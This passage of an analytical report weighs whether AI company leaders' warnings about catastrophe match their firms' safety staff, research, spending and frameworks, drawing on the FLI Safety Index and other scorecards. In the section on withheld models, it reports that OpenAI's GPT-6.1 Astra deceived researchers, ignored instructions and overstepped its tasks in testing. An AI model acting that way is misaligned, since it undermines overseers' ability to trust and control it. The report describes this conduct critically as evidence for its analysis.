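The Information Sharing domain has one indicator on whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk and another on whether the company's people signed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, so FLI gives credit for signing its own petition. The domain's grading scale links grades to what companies say about risk, since its description of a D includes messaging that "downplays risks".

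FLI gives credit for publicly acknowledging extreme risks because, it argues, leaders' willingness to discuss them shows a precautionary approach. That may be right, but it is close to the hypothesis under test.

The Existential Safety domain has a subtler form of the same problem. FLI assumes that the companies it assesses aim to build AI that matches or surpasses people, and asks for their plans to control it. Mensch does not believe in artificial general intelligence, so he has no reason to write such a plan. Mistral's F in this domain therefore reflects his disagreement with FLI about the future of AI as well as any neglect.

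If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators evenly, the two about belief would make up one-thirtieth of the overall score. Full marks on both, rather than none, would raise a company's score by only about 0.13, while Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69. Reviewers were free to weight the two more heavily, but there is little sign in the grades that they did. Meta, whose leader is skeptical, got a D+, slightly above the D given to Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the statement, to xAI, whose owner has warned of catastrophe for over a decade, and to Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders hardly mention it.

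A stricter check drops both domains and averages the other four. Anthropic's letter grades in Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks and Governance are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7 and 3.0, which average 2.68. The table below repeats this calculation for every company. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from rounded grades, because FLI publishes only letters for the domains.

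| Company | FLI's score | Average of six domain letters | Average without Existential Safety and Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
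| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The order barely changes. Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Zhipu, but it is already ahead in the average of all six letter grades, so the swap comes from rounding rather than belief. The letter averages are all lower than FLI's scores, as expected if FLI also rounds domain grades down. Mistral's zero is too low for the same reason. An F covers everything below 0.7, and Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so reviewers must have scored it above zero in at least one domain where it has an F.

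Because of the rounding, the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Removing the two domains raises Meta's score the most, by 0.20, and reduces Google DeepMind's lead over it from 0.90 to 0.75. The two domains therefore tilt the Index against a company with a skeptical leader, but account for only about a sixth of that gap. Without them, xAI still scores poorly and Mistral still comes last.

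This check excludes too much, because Existential Safety also covers published safety research and support for outside researchers, which are safety investment whatever a leader believes. It may also fail to remove all the influence of a leader's views. FLI gave every reviewer the evidence for all six domains, so someone grading a company's tests could also read its leader's remarks about extinction. If a good or bad impression of one affected the grade for the other, recalculating from the published letter grades cannot remove that effect.

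### Other weaknesses, and what FLI does about them

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu returned the survey, and they took the top five places. Returning it is one of the 37 indicators. FLI uses the answers to supplement public evidence and sent the survey to all nine companies, so the other four chose not to fill gaps in that evidence. The companies with the most safety work to report may be the most willing to answer, in which case the survey did not cause their high scores.

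The two Chinese companies in the middle of the table, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, offer a rough test of whether answering the survey affects a company's score. Both release open weights and work under Chinese law, and neither has published a safety framework. Only Zhipu answered the survey, yet their scores differ by 0.01. Candid answers can even count against a company. OpenAI wrote in its response that no policy requires it to notify outside bodies of serious incidents, and FLI then recommended that it commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

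xAI is the company for which the missing answers could matter most. It failed to respond for the first time since the Index began, in the same edition in which it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect its silence. But its F in Current Harms rests on what people did with Grok, and no survey answer would have changed that.

More generally, reviewers can grade only what they can see. In Governance, some found little to assess at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. FLI says that it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, but this helps mainly when companies publish something. Grades could also be too high, because FLI cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are true.

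Both errors favour companies that talk a lot about safety. A leader who often warns of catastrophe may well run a company that also publishes a lot about its precautions. A quieter company that took the same precautions would get a lower grade, which would make the link between warnings and safety look stronger than it is.

FLI's own position on catastrophic risk could also influence the grades. It wants the Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and its reviewers include David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. FLI points to the panel's independence as protection against bias. It chose outside experts without conflicts of interest, averages their grades and publishes the evidence so that others can check the grading. These measures guard against favouritism towards a company,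 but they do less to guard against a shared outlook, since a conviction that AI may kill everyone does not count as a conflict of interest.

A shared outlook should affect how high the grades are more than how the companies rank. Reviewers who expect disaster will find every company's precautions inadequate, and Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel of skeptics would probably grade Mistral higher, but it would have trouble putting the company near the top because Mistral also failed Current Harms, the domain that depends least on anyone's view of extinction. Meta would gain if reviewers cared less about existential plans, but it would fall behind Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud if they cared mostly about present harms.

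Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. Their regulators require them to register algorithms, pass security assessments before release and report certain incidents to the authorities, but much of this information is never made public. FLI acknowledges that companies may make fewer voluntary commitments when binding rules already govern their conduct. One Information Sharing indicator concerns a reporting scheme run by the G7, and FLI notes in its evidence that the Chinese companies are not based in a member country.

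To reduce the unfairness, FLI gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese law for each domain. The briefing may have helped Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, whose ratings, FLI writes, largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. The briefing also suggests that the hidden paperwork contains little about catastrophe, because China has no binding national rule yet on how to assess the risks of frontier AI. DeepSeek works under the same laws and still failed. Even so, the Chinese grades are the least certain in the table. Every leader classified as silent runs a Chinese company, so the Index is weaker evidence about silent leaders than about the others.

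### Leaders' words and their companies' conduct

FLI concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" because leaders' messages don't match company conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Both codings class the leaders of all three companies as warning about catastrophic AI risk, so FLI's conclusion directly challenges judging a company by what its chief executive says.

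At Google DeepMind, the gap is largely between Hassabis's warnings and the parent company's political positions. Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set safety requirements for AI developers, and a trade association that Google belongs to opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires independent audits. Reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

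OpenAI's record is more mixed. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation, but in 2026 it endorsed the Illinois bill. Its co-founder Greg Brockman also helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Reviewers also faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI transparency, but this criticism is shaky because the evidence sheet FLI gave them recorded no public stance by OpenAI on the law. The sheet does cite a letter in which OpenAI urged California to align its rules with federal and international ones.

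Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, but xAI has been silent on most policy questions. Its safety work doesn't match his position either. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that connects a worrying test result to a release decision.

The finding is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears. FLI compares each company with its own leader's words, but the hypothesis is about how companies differ from one another. OpenAI and Google DeepMind fall short of what their leaders say and still outrank every company with a silent or skeptical leader. A leader who dismisses the danger, like Mensch, sets no standard for his company to fall short of. Most of the evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind concerns lobbying rather than safety staff, testing or spending. A company that fights a safety law because it expects rivals to benefit could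 still test its models well. Only xAI both talks about catastrophe and appears to do little to prevent it.

### What other scorecards find

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a different purpose from the AI Safety Index and gives companies no credit for their leaders' beliefs about extinction risk, so comparing the two can show whether the safety ranking depends on FLI's approach. The transparency index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on 100 indicators of what they disclose about subjects including training data, computing power, risk evaluations and the effects of a model once it is in use.

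*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, including eight of the nine in FLI's index, all but Zhipu. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The three highest-scoring companies, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to businesses, and none of them is in FLI's index. Six companies that are in FLI's index (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) were in the middle group with Amazon, and that group averaged 36. Mistral and xAI were in the bottom group.

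Wan and colleagues give DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of 30, so the other four in the middle group average about 40. xAI scored 14, tied for last with the image company Midjourney. Given the averages, that puts Mistral between 16 and 18. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did, and more.

A second check uses the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded leading AI developers to accept in 2023. They include testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. Anthropic, Google and Meta were also among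 the top six, all of which scored at least 60%.

| Company | FLI, summer 2026 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (out of 100) | Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Group average about 40 | 60% or more |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Group average about 40 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the other two) | 2.01 | Group average about 40 | 60% or more |
| Meta | 1.32 | Group average 30 | 60% or more |
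| Zhipu | 0.88 | Not scored | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud (Alibaba in the transparency index) | 0.87 | Group average 30 | Not a signatory |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Group average 30 | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 16 to 18 | Not a signatory |

FLI and the transparency index agree about the top and most of the bottom of the ranking. On both, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do better as a group than the other six of the nine companies, and xAI and Mistral do badly. xAI is the strongest exception to the hypothesis, and its low standing is not peculiar to FLI's panel. Wan and colleagues put xAI last in the same month that FLI's previous edition ranked it fourth, and FLI's grade for xAI has since moved towards theirs.

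The two scorecards disagree about DeepSeek, which is roughly level with Meta on transparency but far below it in the AI Safety Index. One reason is that DeepSeek can disclose a good deal about how it builds a model while publishing almost nothing about how it would prevent a disaster. Another is that the scorecards judged different Meta models. Stanford CRFM (2025), the university centre behind the transparency index, assessed Llama 4, while FLI judged Meta on its newer Muse Spark and found more evaluations than before.

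The transparency scores also depend partly on how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports for Stanford generally scored considerably higher, but among FLI's nine, only Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote theirs. Stanford's researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Anthropic still scored higher than OpenAI, which makes its lead more convincing. xAI and Mistral may have scored low partly because they did not take part.

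The two companies with skeptical leaders have lost the most points since 2024. Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. This fits the hypothesis, but Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators between the two editions, so some of the drop may reflect harder questions. xAI has no earlier score to compare.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide spread in scores mostly reflects how much priority each company gives to transparency, and that outside pressure explains less. Company leaders could therefore influence the scores, but a company may also prioritize transparency because its customers ask for it. The three top-scoring companies have business customers, so their scores fit this explanation at least as well as one based on fear of catastrophe.

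The White House scores are a weaker test of the ranking, because only four of the nine companies signed the commitments and all four are American. The scores do support placing OpenAI above Meta, though Meta's exact score could be anywhere from 60% up to OpenAI's 83%. Meta scored zero on protecting model weights, but so did ten other signatories, and a company that gives its weights away has less reason to guard them. Wang and colleagues argue that such commitments should fit a company's business. Meta's decision to sign may be more relevant to the hypothesis than its score, since in July 2023 it made the same commitments as the three companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement two months earlier.

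AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman evaluated companies' work to avert catastrophic risks, is only partly independent of the index, because FLI uses its list of safety research in the Existential Safety domain. It is also not current, since Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. Ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI are also only partly independent, because FLI took its Safety Frameworks indicators from them.

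The scorecards from FLI, Wan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues do not share evidence, but all three rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the last two teams share members and methods. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google near the top is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The rankings show that these companies document more of their work than most of the others do, but not how much more work they do.

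Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem because they don't rely on what companies write about themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that leading models differ widely in how safely they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst. This broadly fits the low rankings of Mistral and the Chinese companies in the Index, but open weights could explain the pattern just as well as leaders' beliefs.

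## Counting safety staff, research and money

Staff numbers, research output and spending would show how much a company gives up for safety more directly than any scorecard, but companies publish very little about them. In its spring 2026 survey, FLI asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers. Of the five companies that responded, only Zhipu gave a number, reporting "10+" people at its Safety Center. All of them work on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's rules).

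OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four areas of research "and more", and Meta named two teams. None of the three said how many people were involved, and Google DeepMind left the answer blank. Three of these four companies have leaders who warn of catastrophe, so a company whose leaders talk about the danger evidently won't necessarily say how many people work on it.

### The best available headcounts

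The Future of Life Institute's earlier surveys are most useful for xAI. In July 2025 the company told the institute that it had three safety engineers, who did both long-range research and practical work such as jailbreak prevention, and one more person working on product safety. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* cites two people who said the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals. This is the most reliable figure for any of the nine companies, because xAI and the newspaper's sources had different reasons for speaking and their accounts closely agree.

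xAI's team may have shrunk since. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying there is "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Former employees may hold grudges, and Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to make the company faster. But xAI left the staffing question blank in December 2025 and skipped the 2026 survey altogether, so it has offered no newer number to set against the complaint.

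The best figure for OpenAI comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman in spring 2026. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, told the court that about 200 people there work on safety (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*). He included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, prepare for dangerous capabilities, train models on human values, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate problems. OpenAI had a motive to present a large number because it was accused of abandoning its mission, though a witness in court has less freedom to exaggerate than a press office.

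The number of safety staff can change quickly. By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of human-level AI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Altman had signed the extinction statement 15 months earlier.

Safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are harder to count. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives a count of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also mentions about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those figures, about 170 people remain for Anthropic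 and Google DeepMind together. That number is a guess based on a columnist's tally, and Olson's definition of a safety role is unknown.

Field-wide counts give lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. The underlying dataset consists of intuitive guesses for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It includes only 30 people at Google DeepMind, though one reader replied that the team had more than 40. If Kolter's 200 all met the same definition, OpenAI alone would employ a third of the world's technical safety researchers. More likely, many of the 200 do work that the field-wide count leaves out.

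| Company | Safety staff | Date | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | Spring 2026 | Guardrails, evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 170 together, by subtraction | March 2026 | Undefined |
| Google DeepMind | 30 to more than 40 | 2025 | Full-time technical safety research |
| Zhipu | More than 10 | Spring 2026 | Immediate product safety |
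| xAI | Two to four | 2025 | Research, jailbreak prevention, major misuse |
| Meta | Two teams named, no sizes | Spring 2026 | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; security |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No survey answer | | |

The table has no safety headcount for Meta or Mistral, the two companies with skeptical leaders, so the headcounts can't establish whether leaders who warn of catastrophic AI risk hire more safety staff than skeptical ones. Headcounts vary widely even among companies whose leaders warn of it. OpenAI had roughly fifty times as many safety staff in 2026 as xAI reported in 2025.

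### How the definition changes the count

A company can use the word "safety" for several jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Engineers build safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers that detect and block requests for help with a weapon. Content moderators deal with harmful material that users make or post, including sexual images of real people. Alignment research bears most directly on loss of control, and misuse safeguards bear most directly on biological or cyber attacks. Most content moderation has little to do with catastrophe.

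Zhipu's answers to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) show how much a safety headcount depends on which teams are included. In July 2025 the company called its number confidential. For the December edition it reported 20 to 30 people, but that figure covered its evaluation and post-training teams as well as its safety team. Post-training is the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions, and much of it aims to make the model more useful. The 2026 answer of "10+" covers only the Safety Center. The figures make it look as if Zhipu's safety staff halved in about six months, but the narrower definition may account for the whole drop.

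xAI could make its number much larger by counting differently. Musk's social network X, which is part of the same business, has safety teams of its own, and The Washington Post reports that they repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Counting those teams would raise the total without adding anyone whose job is to stop a user from building a cyberweapon.

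A share of all staff is a fairer comparison than a headcount. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in July 2026, puts the company at roughly 4,500 employees. Using Kolter's figure, the share is

200 ÷ 4,500 = 4.4%.

"About 200" could reasonably mean anything from 150 to 250, or 3.3% to 5.6%. The Washington Post's "dozens" refers more narrowly to teams that prevent major harms. If that means 50 people at OpenAI, the share falls to 1.1%. A defensible range is therefore about 1% to 6%, and it is that wide mostly because of disagreement about whom to count.

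The share also depends on the date. In March 2026, OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce during the year, according to Mentat. If it grew to 9,000 employees and kept the same 200 safety staff, their share would fall to 2.2%.

By the same arithmetic, company size alone does not seem to explain xAI's small safety team. To match OpenAI's 4.4% with four safety staff, xAI would have needed a workforce of about 90, and it employed many times that number. Matching even OpenAI's narrow share of 1.1% would have required a workforce of only about 360.

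Reorganisations make these numbers hard to track over time. In August 2026 OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work on biological and cyber threats into the teams that build its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Johannes Heidecke, one of the two safety leads OpenAI named in the FLI survey, has also left. In a note quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI executive Mark Chen told employees that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

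A count of OpenAI's safety staff by team name would now be lower, though many of the people it leaves out may be doing the same work as before. Chen's argument has some force, because a separate risk team can write warnings that the engineers building the model never act on. But people assessing a model may find it harder to object if they work for the executive who wants to launch it, and a headcount doesn't show which effect is larger.

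### Published safety research

Research papers are easier to count than people. FLI uses a list that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for AI Lab Watch up to July 2025 and that FLI's staff extended to 31 May 2026. The list includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from models pursuing the wrong goals. Examples are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check. The list excludes research on making models more capable, papers on factual errors and the technical documents that accompany new models.

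| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 items, or 90%. Under Coding A, the four companies whose leaders warn of catastrophic risk average 28.5 items, the two with skeptical leaders average 4.5, and the three with silent leaders average 1.3. Coding B moves Zhipu into the warning group, which lowers that group's average to 22.8. Under both codings, the difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, though xAI again ranks below Meta.

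Year-to-year changes fit the hypothesis less well. Anthropic's output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Amodei's warnings stayed about as strong. Google DeepMind's output fell from 13 to 9 over the same period, although Hassabis kept warning. Growth in staff and budget could explain Anthropic's rise better than any change in conviction. The 2026 figures cover only five months. At that pace, Anthropic would publish about 19 items over the full year, Google DeepMind 17, OpenAI 12 and Meta 7. That would be Meta's most productive year yet, even though its leader remains skeptical. With numbers this small, two or three papers could change this pattern.

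The count leaves out all research that companies keep private, and it counts minor and major papers equally. It may also miss work published informally. OpenAI told FLI that it now shares unfinished safety research on a blog launched in December 2025, including work on training AI agents to report their own misbehaviour. FLI's list is almost entirely papers, so a company that moves from papers to blog posts could appear to be doing less safety research.

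A paper count is also a poor measure of the work of engineers who build and maintain safeguards. At frontier developers, these engineers usually hold different jobs from the researchers who try out new ideas. OpenAI published nine items in 2025 and had about 200 safety staff a few months later, so most of them were probably not employed mainly to write papers. Zhipu has at least ten people on product safety and no papers on the list. xAI also has no papers on the list, which is harder to excuse because the company told FLI in 2025 that its three safety engineers did fundamental research as well as practical work.

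FLI's criteria also favour companies whose leaders share its concerns. The risk that most worries Mensch is chatbots' influence on their users, but if Mistral studied it, little of that work might qualify as relevant to extreme risks. This restriction is reasonable for a test about catastrophic risk, but it means a zero in the table doesn't rule out research on other harms.

### Money and computing power

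Computing power is a good measure of priorities because chips running safety experiments can't train new models or serve customers at the same time. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a new team, Superalignment, meant to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. The Next Web recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote publicly at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kolter told the court in 2026 that other teams now do some of Superalignment's research, but that doesn't show whether they get close to 20% of the company's computing power.

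The pledge would have been hard to check even if OpenAI had kept the team. A fifth of a company's 2023 computing power is a much smaller share of what it has three years later, and only 2% if the total grew tenfold. A useful pledge would set a share of current use, define which experiments count and give an outsider access to the records.

Companies disclose more about the money they give to outsiders. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI also offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, and Anthropic usually offers the same amount. Anthropic also runs a fellowship that pays for four months of safety research guided by its staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all provide mentors for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers.

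FLI also credits Google DeepMind with a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year. At that rate, the fund's total would exceed OpenAI's grant within a year or two, but FLI's evidence is a page on a third-party website, so the company needs to confirm the figure. FLI found no dedicated grants or mentoring at the other six companies. This split again matches leaders' views fairly well. Under Coding A, xAI is the only warning company without such support. Under Coding B, Zhipu is also a warning company without it.

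These grants are small next to the probable cost of a company's own staff. OpenAI offered a salary of $550,000 for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If all 200 of its safety staff earned that much, their salaries would cost

200 × $550,000 = $110 million a year.

Most of them surely earn less than the head of a team, but the calculation also leaves out shares, bonuses and computing power. The $7.5 million grant would pay about 14 people at that rate for a year. Comparing companies by their grants therefore risks ranking them on a small part of their spending.

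OpenAI told FLI that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation had made a much larger initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months. OpenAI did not say how much would go to safety research. Even 1% of the first $1 billion would be $10 million, more than the company's grant to the Alignment Project, but a foundation paying for medical research and AI standards is different from a company increasing its safety teams' budget.

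Companies that release open weights help outside safety researchers in a way that grant totals don't measure. Anyone can study the internals of models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral without asking permission, and DeepSeek also publishes intermediate versions saved during training, which show how a model develops. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve this level of access for selected testers. But the open-weight companies release weights as part of their business model and would probably do so even if nobody studied the models for safety, so the releases are weak evidence that these companies are willing to spend anything on safety research.

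### The cost of not releasing a model

A company also invests in safety when it gives up sales. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

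Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal testing, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

The cost to OpenAI was the extra profit the better model would have earned until a replacement arrived, plus any spending on it that didn't help later models. OpenAI hasn't published either amount. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited only weeks. The delay was still a real sacrifice for a company in a close race with its rivals, and OpenAI could have pointed to the model's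 greater abilities and launched it anyway.

The company probably cancelled the model for commercial reasons as well as safety. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that lies about its work or opens applications without permission, so a leader who cared only about profit might have made the same decision. A public failure after release could also have brought lawsuits and new regulation. The more a model's faults annoy customers, the weaker its cancellation is as evidence that a leader fears catastrophe. Withholding a model that customers would have liked, because it could help someone make a biological weapon, would be stronger evidence.

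Anthropic's treatment of Mythos is closer to that. The model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, and FLI cites it as an example of capabilities that companies considered too consequential to release without tight restrictions. The capabilities that made Mythos dangerous also made it valuable to security firms, so limiting access meant turning away customers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, but the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days. Revenue lost to that order doesn't count as Anthropic's safety investment, because the company didn't choose to give it up.

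If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta made a similar sacrifice under a skeptical leader when it delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security. That delay may have been longer than the wait for OpenAI's replacement model. Comparing the two would require knowing how much each company expected to earn and how much of the delay came from ordinary engineering problems. It would also require knowing about delays that companies never announce and dangerous models that they released on schedule because nobody had tested them well enough to find the danger.

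## Checking which companies have a safety framework and what it covers

OpenAI's and Meta's delays were single decisions, and outsiders learned of them only because the companies chose to mention them. A safety framework is more useful for comparing companies because the company publishes it in advance and says what would make it hold back a model.

As of 3 June 2026, five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, according to FLI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud had not.

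### Who promised a framework and who published one

Seven of the nine had promised to do so under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which a group of companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

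*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists 12 signatories that went on to publish a framework and six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

| Company | Framework in force on 3 June 2026 | Signed in Seoul | Signed Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026); Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | Yes | No |
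| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025); Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes | No |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Yes | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | None | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | None | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | No | Yes |
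| DeepSeek | None | No | Yes |

The Chinese commitments come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", to run regular penetration tests and to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields. Much of the rest concerns ordinary reliability, such as how well a model performs in healthcare, finance and law. FLI's summary of the commitments includes nothing like the Seoul promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. A company could keep all of these commitments without saying which capabilities would lead it to hold back a model.

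Under Coding A, all four leaders coded as warning run companies with a framework, as does Zuckerberg, one of the two skeptical leaders. None of the three silent leaders does. Under Coding B, four of the five warning leaders run companies with a framework. The fifth is Zhipu's chief executive, who is coded as warning because he signed a call to ban superintelligence. His company has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

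In this check, nationality matches which companies have a framework even better than leaders' views do. All five companies with a framework are American or American-owned, and the other four are neither. But companies elsewhere do publish frameworks. The 12 on Stelling and colleagues' list include G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada.

### What the five frameworks cover

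Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, an older one focused on the dangers that most concern the company and a newer one written to address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that the new document explained how its practices matched laws in California and Europe. In the grid below, a risk counts as covered if either framework includes it.

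| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no threshold |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under loss of control | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Lower tier of harm only | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Exploratory | In the newer document only | Exploratory | Scams only | No |
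| Use inside the company | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |

All five companies cover weapons and cyberattacks, but they differ on newer risks. A model can do damage before any customer uses it, for example by sabotaging the research it helps with, so use inside the company matters too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, credits OpenAI with giving this danger prominence in 2025 but calls its plans for misaligned models totally inadequate. Google DeepMind applies its misuse rules only to models it releases, but its rules on automated research and misalignment also cover risky internal uses.

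In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation in its Preparedness Framework and said it would instead address the risk by restricting political uses in its terms of service and watching for violations (Fortune, 2025). Harmful manipulation reappeared as a heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Given that document's purpose, the law probably explains the return better than a change of mind does.

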